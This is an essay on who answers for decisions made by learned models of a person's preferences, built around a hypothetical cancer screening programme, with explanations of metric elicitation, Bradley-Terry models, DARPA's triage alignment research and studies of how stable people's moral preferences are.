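# Responsibility and accountability for decisions made by learned models of a person's preferences

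## What it means to answer for a decision

A preference model is a function, learned from someone's answers or past choices, that scores or ranks options as that person would. It can then select, rank or decide in the person's place, for example by sorting grant applications, ordering a waiting list, or picking the software that a hospital runs. The decision-maker is the person or body that has authority over the choice and whose preferences the model should represent. When such a decision turns out badly, somebody may have to answer for it, and both moral philosophy and the study of public administration have worked out in some detail what answering involves.

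In a hypothetical case, the head of a cancer screening programme has to choose one of several diagnostic models. All of them miss some cancers and raise some false alarms, and none is best on both counts, so the choice depends on how many false alarms one would accept to catch one more cancer. The head has never put a number on that, so an analyst runs a preference elicitation, in which the head compares hypothetical classifiers two at a time by their error rates and says which is better. An algorithm learns from the answers how the head weighs the two kinds of error, and the programme installs the diagnostic model that scores best under those weights. The elicitation is a black box to the head, who cannot see how it works. Some months later, the diagnostic model passes a patient's scan as clear, but the patient turns out to have a tumour that a more sensitive candidate would have flagged.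 When the patient asks why the programme was using that model, the head says that the algorithm chose it.

The reply is accurate in a narrow sense, because nobody at the programme went through the list and picked this one. Whether it answers the patient's question depends on what the patient is asking for.

### The drunken captain

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible" with a story about a ship's captain. In Rubel, Castro and Pham's retelling in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts him of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the loss of life and property.

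The captain was responsible for the ship's safety before anything went wrong, because that is a captain's job. This is role responsibility, which obliges its holder to look ahead in some domain and act to avoid bad outcomes there. The head of screening likewise has a duty to choose a suitable diagnostic model, and hiring an analyst to work out the weights does not remove that duty. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a role responsibility should be clear, suit the context, be something the person can fulfil with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A head without statistical training cannot check a learning algorithm line by line, but can ask to see the learned weights and a few of the choices that follow from them.

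The captain's drinking was also responsible for the wreck, in the sense in which a storm is responsible for a flood. For causal responsibility, Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be a cause of the event, even if it is not the only or the main one. They suggest testing whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the event. The head's answers, the analyst's questions, the learning algorithm and the shortlist of candidates can all pass this test. So when the head says that the algorithm chose, the head is naming one real cause, but the others are still causes too.

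Suppose the captain drank because of extreme clinical anxiety. The captain still caused the wreck, but may have lacked capacity responsibility, the understanding and self-control without which a person can't sensibly be held responsible. Rubel and colleagues count access to relevant information as part of this capacity, which gives the head their best defence. If nobody explained that a few dozen quick comparisons would settle which model read patients' scans, the head lacked information that a responsible chooser needs. If the analyst offered to explain and the head declined, the defence is much weaker, because responsibility can be traced back to that refusal, as it can to a captain's first drink.

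Liability, the remaining sense, concerns who is punished or has to pay for the harm. In Hart's story, both the captain and his employer are liable, even though the employer was not on the ship. A hospital may likewise owe compensation for a choice its directors took no part in.

These senses depend on one another. For Rubel and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome when role, cause and capacity are all present. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) distinguishes six concepts and describes how judgements about one inform judgements about another. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions' (2011) reading of Vincent, causation alone never makes anyone responsible for an outcome, because every outcome has many causes and only somebody's duties can justify singling one out. The screening case supports this, since people could argue indefinitely about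 whether the head or the algorithm "really" made the choice, but it is fairly easy to say whose job it was to ensure that the programme ran a suitable model.

Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can cause things and can have tasks, which an engineer typically defines, but they argue that it cannot have duties or liability. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. They also hold that it is not a moral agent, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion from its lack of consciousness or understanding. Saying that an algorithm "chose" something can therefore mean that it caused an outcome and completed a task, but not that a duty passed to it.

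### Attributable, answerable, accountable

Philosophers disagree about what moral responsibility consists in. In a 1996 essay, Gary Watson described two "faces" of it. The first is attributability. As Levy summarizes it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to a person if it expresses who they are and where they stand on questions of value. The second is accountability. A person is accountable for an action if others may fairly sanction them for it. Watson separated the two because sanctions raise a question of fairness that attribution does not. The entry *Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his example of someone who grew up in such squalid circumstances that respect for the usual moral standards was overwhelmingly hard to acquire. That person's cruelty may be entirely attributable to them, but full blame may still be unfair.

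Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third conception, answerability, which concerns the reasons a person takes to justify what they do. In the example, the choice of diagnostic model is attributable to the head if the weights behind the choice express how bad the head considers a missed cancer compared with a false alarm. The head is answerable for the choice if others can sensibly ask the head why those weights are right. The head is accountable for it if the patient or someone acting for the patient may fairly blame or penalise the head.

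Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, denied that these are three kinds of responsibility. On Smith's account, being morally responsible for something is simply being open in principle to demands to justify it. Smith treats accountability as this same responsibility in cases where the person has broken an obligation to someone, and does not count attributability alone as a form of responsibility.

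One case that Shoemaker and Smith dispute matters a good deal for learned preferences. Shoemaker imagines a mother who judges her son, a serial killer, worthless but cannot stop caring about him. He thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify her care, yet the care shows who she is, so it is attributable to her although she is not answerable for it. Smith replies that the care probably does rest on reasons found in a shared history, since a mother who gave the boy up at birth would not feel it. Smith concedes that examples like this cannot settle the matter, and puts more weight on another argument. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a person does, yet few people would call the sufferer responsible for it. According to Smith, the natural explanation is that nobody thinks the sufferer answerable for it.

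The head of screening probably answered the comparison questions by feel. If a preference of that sort resembles the mother's care, the learned weights could truly be the head's own even if the head has no reasons to give for them. Smith would still hold the head answerable, because a person need not have thought about their reasons at the time, or remember them now, as long as there were some and others can reasonably expect the person to defend them. This seems the better standard for someone who chooses on behalf of patients. If the head can report only a feeling about missed cancers, the patient still hasn't been told why the programme should run on that feeling.

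Marina Oshana, whose view Rubel and colleagues draw on, holds that a person is accountable for an act when it is appropriate that they explain what they intended in doing it. On this view, the head would owe the patient an explanation of what the elicitation was for and why its result seemed good enough to install.

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the most basic kind of responsibility as an ability to explain oneself as a rational being, and recognises two ways of doing it. A justification gives the reasons that made the act right. An excuse admits that the act was not right and gives good reasons for having been in the state, such as fear or confusion, that led to it. Someone who blames a gust of wind does neither, and describes themselves as an object that something happened to. So does someone who says "the algorithm chose it". Rubel and colleagues call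 it agency laundering when a person uses such a process to hide their own part in a decision. The head could have offered a justification, by defending the weights, or an excuse, perhaps that the analyst's questions would have confused anyone. Gardner adds that someone who is pushed into a bystander must still answer for not shouting a warning, if a warning would have prevented the collision. Similarly, even a head who merely went along with the procedure has to explain why nobody checked the chosen model before it went live, if a check would have caught the problem.

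### Someone entitled to ask

Macnamara's *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that responsibility is "a triadic relationship" in which someone is responsible to others for something. In Smith's notion of answerability, those others can be hypothetical, so a person can be answerable in principle even when nobody is in a position to demand an answer. Patients need a notion that requires someone to be in that position, and the study of public administration supplies one.

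In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which is about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from providing information, even if no penalty follows. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman can be very effective at getting redress, even though ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone.

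The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes transparency, such as publishing the learned weights on a website, and consultation, such as asking patients beforehand how to weigh the errors. A hospital might offer either instead. Transparency helps a forum but does not supply one, and consultation may well improve the weights, but neither obliges the head to explain the choice afterwards to anyone in particular.

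Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum that a public official may face: a minister or parliament, the courts, auditors and inspectors, professional tribunals, and interest groups such as a patients' association. All five could question the head of screening, but they would apply different tests. A court would look at whether the choice was lawful, a medical tribunal at whether it met professional standards, and a patients' association might care most about whose values went into it. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. He doubts that interest groups are full forums yet, since they often cannot judge an official or impose consequences.

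A forum also needs the right to demand answers. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) divides answerability into one party's capacity and willingness to reveal their reasons and a counterpart's entitlement to request them. Without that entitlement, an explanation is voluntary, and whoever gives it can stop as soon as the questions become awkward. Goetze illustrates this with a rejected loan applicant in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog. The applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons and, if they are poor, go to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator. A computer system responds only to the inputs its designers provided for, and blaming it achieves nothing. Goetze cites a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, according to which a computer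 must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable".

Entitlement can fail for moral reasons as well. Many philosophers hold that a person who has broken a norm without repenting lacks the standing to blame others for breaking it, although they disagree about why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A hospital board that approved the elicitation plan without reading it is badly placed to blame the head for accepting the result the same way, but this does not affect the patient's standing to blame the head.

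### The parties

A forum might call others besides the head. At least five parties contribute to a decision that a learned preference model makes or shapes, and each has different things to explain.

| Party | In the screening example | A question for them |
|---|---|---|
| The person whose preferences the model learns | The head of screening | Are these your weights, and why are they right? |
| The analyst who designs the elicitation | The person who wrote the comparison questions | Why did you ask about these errors and leave out others? |
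| The developer | The makers of the learning algorithm and of the diagnostic models | What did you test, and what limits did you tell buyers about? |
| The organisation that deploys the model | The screening programme | Why did you let learned weights settle this, and who checked them? |
| Whoever acts on the output | The radiologist who sent the patient home | Why did you accept this result for this patient? |

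With so many contributors, an outsider can hardly tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding the organisation to account as a whole, by making the person at the top answer for everyone, by picking any member to answer for the whole, or by judging each individual on their own contribution. Bovens finds the last strategy the most morally adequate, but it is also the most laborious. The head of screening would answer as the person at the top because of the office, no matter whose values the weights express, but as an individual contributor for the responses they gave the analyst.

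The right to an explanation may also not extend to the people whose choices changed the outcome. Loi and Spielkamp describe a personnel officer who ranks job candidates with unsuitable software. Management has given the officer poor training and little time, and has encouraged using the software in every case. The officer can give honest reasons for the ranking, but they are not good enough. A rejected candidate is entitled to an explanation from the officer but not from the officer's boss. Similarly, a patient could question the radiologist at length and never learn that an analyst had written the comparison questions.

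Goetze argues that developers and deploying institutions should come forward without waiting for a forum to establish blame, even in a responsibility gap, where no one meets the usual conditions for blame. Goetze compares them to a parent whose child has done some damage. The parent did not control the child, but should still explain, apologise and put things right. Likewise, those who build or run a system should explain its decisions, repair its errors, and replace it if nobody can explain it. Goetze holds them to this because the system comes out of their professional work, which makes their own agency hard to separate from the system's behaviour.

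That reason seems to apply with more force to a person whose own preferences the system has learned. Loi and Spielkamp describe an ideal form of delegation in which the person keeps full responsibility for what the system does, because it merely carries out their will and they understand how relying on it affects their own beliefs and values. They think this rarely occurs, partly because systems often serve somebody else's goals, as a social network does when its designers built it to hold its users' attention. Learning a preference model from the decision-maker is an attempt to remove that obstacle. The head of screening could point to the vendor if a vendor had set the weights, or to a thousand strangers if the programme had averaged their answers. Here the weights came from the head, which may change who must answer for the missed cancer, and for how much of it.

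## How a person's preferences become a model

The head of screening's responsibility for the choice depends partly on how the head's answers were turned into weights. The procedure in the example is metric elicitation, which Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues introduced in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018). Their main illustration is also a doctor diagnosing cancer, and the method is meant to recover the doctor's weights from as few questions as possible. It uses comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they assign absolute values.

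### From comparisons to weights

A confusion matrix records how often a classifier is right and wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people screened have cancer, and that a candidate model flags 8 of them along with 90 healthy people. The matrix then has 8 true positives, 2 false negatives (missed cancers), 90 false positives (false alarms) and 900 true negatives. The true positives and true negatives are enough to describe the model, because the number of people with cancer is the same whichever model the programme uses. A model that catches 8 of the 10 cancers must miss the other 2.

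Hiranandani and colleagues express each entry as a share of all patients. In the simplest version of the method, they assume that the doctor ranks classifiers by a linear metric:

score = w₁ × (true positives) + w₀ × (true negatives)

Here w₁ is the weight on people with cancer and w₀ is the weight on healthy people. Doubling both weights would not change which classifier ranks higher, so the analyst can scale them to add up to 1, leaving one unknown. If w₁ is 0.8 and w₀ is 0.2, one missed cancer is as bad as four false alarms.

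The weights also determine how best to use an estimate of risk. If a patient has cancer with probability p, flagging them adds w₁p to the score on average, and clearing them adds w₀(1 − p). The best classifier therefore flags everyone for whom w₁p ≥ w₀(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ w₀ when the weights add up to 1. Each pair of weights corresponds to one risk threshold, so the analyst can find the threshold whose results the doctor likes best and calculate the weights from it.

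A binary search finds that threshold quickly. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the classifier catches fewer cancers and raises fewer false alarms, and for someone with a linear metric the score rises to a single peak and then falls. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) presents the first working interface for the method. In the first round of its search, the person compares the confusion matrices for thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each with the next. A head whose ideal threshold is 0.2 will prefer 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1, so the ideal must lie below 0.5. The next round divides the interval from 0 to 0.5 in the same way. After five rounds the interval is about 0.03 wide, and the search stops and uses the midpoint as w₀. This takes twenty comparisons, or at most fifteen with a shortcut in *Classification Performance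 Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) that needs no more than three per round.

Hiranandani and colleagues proved that each halving of the uncertainty requires only one more round, and that no other method can do fundamentally better. They also proved that the error stays small if the person answers wrongly only when two classifiers are almost equally good by the person's own standard. In their experiments, though, a program with hidden weights simulated the doctor's answers. The method recovered those weights almost exactly, but the simulated preferences were of precisely the kind the method assumes.

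Ali and colleagues tried the procedure on ten people, half of whom reported no knowledge of healthcare. The weights on cancers ranged from 0.641 to 0.969, so one participant would accept fewer than two false alarms to avoid a missed cancer, while others would accept about 31. Each participant then answered fifteen more comparisons without knowing that these were a check. The learned weights predicted between 73% and 100% of the answers, and more than 85% for nine of the ten people. Ali and colleagues concede that they had no baseline for comparison. A rough guess at the weights might also do fairly well, since many random pairs of classifiers differ widely. Every participant knew that missing cancers was worse than raising false alarms, but the procedure quantified how much worse, which none of them could say with full confidence.

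### What the weights do to a patient

Suppose the head's answers produce weights of 0.8 on cancers and 0.2 on healthy patients. The model then flags anyone whose risk p satisfies 0.8p ≥ 0.2(1 − p), which means a risk of at least 20%. With equal weights, the threshold would be 50%.

If 100 patients each have a 30% risk of cancer, flagging all of them catches 30 cancers and raises 70 false alarms. Under the head's weights, flagging them all is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 and clearing them all is worth 0.2 × 70 = 14, so the model flags them. Under equal weights, flagging is worth 15 and clearing is worth 35, so the model clears all 100 and misses the 30 cancers.

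Both settings use the same scans and the same risk estimates. Under either, a patient with a 10% risk goes home and a patient with a 60% risk gets a follow-up. For patients between 20% and 50%, the outcome depends on the weights. An engineer could correctly explain to one of these patients how the model arrived at 30%, but that explanation would apply equally well to a programme that flagged them. Explaining why this programme sent them home requires mentioning the weights. The same is true if the programme picks from a shortlist of finished models, because the weights determine which ranks first.

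A board that reads "0.8 on cancers" in a report cannot tell which policy it is approving unless the report also gives the units. An analyst could apply the weights to shares of all patients or to rates, meaning the proportion of cancers that the model catches and the proportion of healthy people that it clears. Ali and colleagues' participants said that seeing such rates would have helped. If 1 in 100 people screened has cancer, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 put the threshold at a risk of 20% when applied to shares but about 0.25% when applied to rates, and the programme would flag far more people at the lower threshold.

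### Prices and delays

Hospitals also care about a model's price and speed, which a confusion matrix doesn't include. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds a weighted term to the linear metric for each cost, such as price or delay, and for each reward. The method uses accuracy on one class as a reference and runs a separate binary search to find the ratio of each other weight to the reference weight. In each search, the person compares classifiers that differ in only two respects, such as price and accuracy on cancers, so each answer depends only on the ratio between those two weights.

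The experiments narrow each ratio to within 0.001, which takes ten rounds of four comparisons. A problem with two classes and two further attributes has three ratios to find and so takes 120 comparisons, while one with three classes and three attributes has five ratios and takes 200. The recovered weights matched the hidden ones to two decimal places, but the data were synthetic and a program again played the user. Probably no one could answer 200 comparisons consistently to a thousandth. At the looser precision that Ali and colleagues used, the smaller problem would take 60 comparisons.

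Bhateja and colleagues also had to invent the trade-off between accuracy and cost, and used a quarter of an ellipse. A real hospital would know only the few products on sale, and they accept that their algorithm would not apply as it stands if users could compare only classifiers that exist. The method also assumes that an extra unit of an attribute is always worth the same. They give the length of a chatbot's answers as a counterexample, because more detail helps up to a point and then makes the answer tedious. With three or more classes, the metric counts only correct classifications, so mistaking an aggressive tumour for a slow-growing one would count the same as mistaking it for healthy tissue.

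*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) takes a similar approach to classifiers that may give an imprecise answer, for example by leaving open whether a lump is benign. The user compares the output of a precise classifier with the output of one that can be imprecise, which helps establish how much imprecision they would accept.

### Inconsistent answers and past decisions

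People do not always give the same answer to the same question, especially when the options are close. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, allows for this. It assigns each option a utility u and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

The probability that the person picks A depends only on the difference between the two options' utilities. If they are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A is ahead by 1, the person picks it about 73% of the time, and if A is ahead by 3, about 95%. To learn someone's preferences, an analyst writes each option's utility as a weighted sum of its attributes and finds the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

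A Bradley-Terry model tolerates mistakes better than a binary search does. If the head clicks the wrong button in the first round of a binary search, the search may discard the half of the interval that contains the right threshold, and no later answer can bring it back. In a Bradley-Terry model, the mistake is one improbable answer among many, and the others can outweigh it. However, the size of the fitted weights reflects both how much the person cares about an attribute and how consistently they answered, so only the ratios between the weights are safe to read as trade-offs.

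A model of a person's preferences can also be built from their past decisions. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) describes earlier work on combat triage that used case-based reasoning, in which a system finds past cases similar to the new one and follows what the decision-maker did then. The past cases were labeled with the decision-maker's attributes.

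A past decision can be treated as a comparison, though nobody designed it to be informative. Suppose the head once bought a model that caught 2 more cancers per 1,000 people than its rival but raised 6 more false alarms. The purchase implies that the head considers a missed cancer at least as bad as three false alarms. That puts the weight on cancers at 0.75 or more, with no upper limit implied by the purchase. But if the head bought that model because the rival was over budget, the purchase implies nothing about cancers. An algorithm given only the purchase record would treat both cases alike.

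### Language models set to a medic's traits

In the Moment, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, uses language models instead of the formula used in metric elicitation. It first studied medical triage, in which medics must decide whom to treat first and experienced people often disagree. DARPA (2022) planned a numerical score for how closely an algorithm aligned with a human decision-maker, to predict whether users would trust the algorithm.

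To model a medic's preferences, a team first has to measure them. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) combine psychological questionnaires with short triage scenarios, each meant to bring out one attribute, such as how far the medic favours patients who are likely to recover a good quality of life. They record each attribute as a probability distribution, since people express a trait more strongly in some situations than in others. Their early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per scenario. They asked fewer and used statistical smoothing to fill in the distribution, so part of each profile comes from the smoothing.

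A language model then has to act on the profile. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes, such as fairness and risk aversion, and prompted models to decide as someone high or low in one attribute would. Without such a prompt, the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, picked the option matching the target about half the time. With the prompt and repeated sampling, it did so 83% of the time for "high" targets and 86% for "low" ones. The researchers decided which options counted as high or low, so the result shows that a model can follow a description of a trait, but not that it decides as any actual medic would.

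The trait a model is steered towards can change who gets help first. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a medic has two patients, a thief and a person who was hurt trying to stop him, and the thief is more seriously injured. An unsteered model chooses to treat the thief first. When steered towards "moral desert", the same model chooses the other patient first because of that person's greater "moral merit".

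In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the language model now only scores every option on every attribute, and a separate formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the person's target profile. Anyone reviewing the decision can see the scores and the target. Unlike in a linear metric, a higher score on a valued attribute doesn't always help. If the target for moral desert is 0.7, an option that scores 0.6 beats one that scores 0.9.

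In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report the programme's results with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured each person's attributes, such as how far they favour members of their own unit, then showed them decisions by an AI with a similar profile, an AI with a very different profile, and an unaligned baseline. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Trust correlated only weakly with alignment (about 0.22, or roughly 5% of the variation in trust). Because participants had to choose one of the two AIs, the 85% doesn't show how many would have handed over the decision if they could have kept it.

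British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025. They reviewed decisions by a supposed lead medic and learned only afterwards that it was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a 2026 announcement by Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. The announcement gives no results.

DARPA (2023) had planned to move on to mass-casualty triage in the second phase, but that phase focused on cybersecurity instead. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the contractors, gives the phase's goal as raising the share of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the aim as "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which no person supervises the individual decisions. Such a target measures how willing people are to delegate, so a system could meet it by winning their confidence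 without deciding as they would.

### Choices that other people make

The person who answers the questions supplies only part of a preference model. Analysts and developers supply the rest, usually before the questioning starts.

Analysts decide which attributes count. Hu and colleagues took theirs from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that any list of attributes that may steer a model will be somewhat subjective or arbitrary. The model can learn to give an attribute zero weight if the person ignores it, but it cannot learn a weight for an attribute that the analyst left out of the questions. If the head's comparisons never distinguish fast-growing cancers from slow ones, the model will treat them as equally bad to miss, whatever the head thinks.

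The people who build the model also decide which questions to ask. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of comparing two patients who need a kidney, described by their working hours, the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents and their time on the waiting list. An analyst can draw such pairs at random or use active learning, which uses the answers so far to pick the next pair that should reveal the most. In simulations, active learning needed fewer questions when its assumptions roughly held, but could do no better than random questions, or worse, when the person's preferences changed a lot along the way.

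The form of the function is another decision. When Keswani and colleagues simulated people who decide by a small decision tree, a learner restricted to linear models still predicted their choices rather badly after active learning. The procedure may not reveal such a mismatch. Suppose the head's actual rule is to catch at least 90% of cancers and then have as few false alarms as possible. The binary search would run normally, find the threshold at which the model catches 90% of cancers in the test data, and record it as a pair of weights. If the programme later expands to a region where tumours are harder to see, the model might catch only 80% with the same weights, which would break the head's rule even though nobody had changed a setting.

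If several people answer, someone has to combine their answers. Two participants at the extremes of Ali and colleagues' study gave cancers weights of 0.969 and 0.641. The average weight is 0.805, which puts the threshold at just under 20%. Another option is to average the number of false alarms each would accept per missed cancer, about 31 and 1.8. That gives 16.5, and a threshold of just under 6%. From the same two people's answers, a patient with a 10% risk goes home under the first average and gets a follow-up under the second. Averaging can also hide disagreement. In one dataset that Adams and colleagues adapted, three annotators judged each response and opposite judgements cancelled out, so a response that divided them could score the same as one to which the value in question did not apply.

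Finally, developers decide what the system does in cases unlike any the person considered. A linear metric applies the existing weights, and a case-based system follows the nearest precedent, even if it isn't very similar. Adams and colleagues give the language model the five example scenarios whose wording is most similar to the new one. When such guidance doesn't cover a case, the model may fall back on its default tendencies. Before any steering, one of the models Hu and colleagues tested chose the "high" option 61% of the time. A developer could instead have the system return unfamiliar cases to the person, but someone would still have to define which cases count as unfamiliar.

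### What is opaque, and to whom

The head does not understand how the elicitation works, but the analyst does and could explain the search for a threshold in a few minutes. The result is a pair of numbers, which the head could check even without that explanation by considering whether a missed cancer is about as bad as four false alarms.

A learned function that nobody can read is harder to check. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) note that even a neural network's developers find its inner structure very hard to understand. They trained networks on people's preferences among recipes, queried them with sampled pairs, and fitted a set of logical rules to the answers. The rules show which features of a recipe the network appears to reward or penalise, and they translate easily into ordinary language. But the rules approximate the network,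 which in turn approximates the person, so if a decision-maker disagrees with a rule, the error could be in either approximation. If the screening programme had used such a network to rank diagnostic models, the head could not have checked the trade-off just by reading two weights.

An organisation can also keep readable weights secret from the people they affect. It might fear bad publicity, since a published weight would show how many false alarms the organisation would accept to avoid one missed cancer. Bhateja and colleagues, worried about this reaction, recommend encrypting the learned values so that even authorised users cannot read them. Encryption would also prevent the decision-maker from inspecting a model that anyone could otherwise understand. Ending this secrecy requires no technical advance, because whoever holds the weights could disclose them.

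The screening programme's diagnostic model is also a black box, and perhaps nobody can say why it gave a particular scan a 30% risk. The head could still explain why the programme sends patients with a 30% risk home or calls them back, because that part of the decision depends on two weights that the head can read.

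## Does the model carry the person's values?

The head can read the two weights, but they may not match how the head values missed cancers and false alarms. Suppose the programme tells the patient that the diagnostic model only did what the head prefers. If that is true, the choice is attributable to the head, and the patient can ask the head to defend it. If it is false, the head may have to answer for installing weights without checking them, but not for a view the head never held. Whether the claim is true depends on the preference model's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the person's preferences, including in cases nobody asked them about.

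A model can fail to match a person's values even when everyone is honest and the algorithm works as designed. Most of the evidence comes from one hypothetical task, in which people choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Like the head's comparisons, the task requires weighing harms to other people and has no established correct answers. The participants were mostly members of the public, so doctors' answers might be either more or less consistent.

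### The same question on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people were less likely to recognise them. The researchers measured a person's stability on a repeated pair as the percentage of times they made their more frequent choice, so the lowest possible score was 50%.

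In the larger study, which had 52 participants, stability was at least 99% on three pairs that almost everyone judged alike and averaged 86% to 88% on three controversial pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. If someone is 86% stable on a pair, two of their answers will match only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), because either answer could be the unusual one.

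Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one controversial pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back less than 2% of the time. The similarity of the two patients' scores predicted the changes better. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and found that people changed their answers more often when their model scored the two patients about the same. That result is partly circular, since changing answers on a pair pulls its fitted scores together. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided the problem by fitting the weights to other pairs only, and found the same pattern among 404 people. Their participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on pairs with more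 trade-offs.

If people wavered only on close calls, metric elicitation would be little affected, because Hiranandani and colleagues' proof allows for that kind of error. But the trade-off a person makes also seems to change between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' choices over all possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people on about 73%. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person arises because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Even when a program answered by a fixed rule, models trained on its separate sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. The remaining difference of about nine percentage points probably comes from the person.

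Suppose the head's own answers put the weight on cancers at 0.8 on Monday and 0.7 on Friday. The risk threshold for a follow-up rises from 20% to 30%, so a patient with a 25% risk gets a follow-up under Monday's weights but not under Friday's.

It isn't obvious which set the programme should use. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Their earlier answers are the better guide if they were getting tired, but the later ones are better if they were working out what they thought, and a record of choices looks the same in both cases. One type of preference model was also wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable, and its predictions for the least stable group usually got worse over time. The sessions covered two weeks at most, whereas a screening programme might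 keep the same weights for years.

### People who would rather not choose

Comparison questions usually offer only two answers, but some people have no preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. One group had to pick a patient each time, while the other could also say they would flip a coin.

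| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

Many preference models assume that an undecided person finds the options about equal and would pick at random if forced. If so, splitting the 275 coin flips evenly should reproduce the result of the group that had to choose. The even split gives the more popular patient 77% of the votes, but that patient got 83% in the forced group. Leaving out the coin flips gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient if a choice had been forced. So many of these people probably leaned one way and still preferred not to act on it.

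McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. A model trained on the forced choices will select the lighter drinker on the basis of one drink a week, which most of these people would not do themselves.

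A second experiment, with 132 people in each group, tested several explanations of indecision. McElfresh and colleagues wrote each one as a formula with a utility for each patient and a threshold. People might be undecided when the two utilities are close, when both patients have a strong claim, when neither does, or when neither patient is better on every feature. They also tried a formula in which people are undecided when the utilities are far apart. They fitted each formula to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on another 20.

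No single explanation suited everyone. Among the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, closeness gave the best predictions for 29 and two strong claims did for 22. The standard model came first for only five. A neural network came first for 30 but predicted badly for many of the others, and it didn't explain why anyone was undecided. For people who had been forced to choose, the better formulas typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 63%, compared with 58% for the standard model. The gain is modest, but it suggests that indecision affects answers even when people can't express it.

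The binary search in the screening example doesn't let the head answer "can't say". Suppose the head would consider any threshold between 10% and 30% reasonable. Forced answers will still produce a single figure, such as 20%, and a patient with a 15% risk will go home because that figure is more precise than the head's views. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a decision-maker may be indifferent between two patients who each care about the outcome. If the analyst reported the whole range, the programme would at least know that it needed another reason for choosing a threshold within it.

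### Rules that a weighted sum misses

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they would allocate kidneys. Ten used thresholds or otherwise didn't count a feature in proportion to its size. Some asked only whether a patient had any dependents, and one explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others counted dependents only if the patient or the children were young. Some participants ranked the features and chose between patients using the most important one that clearly differed, while others gave each patient points. Many said adding up weights came closest to describing what they did, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much.

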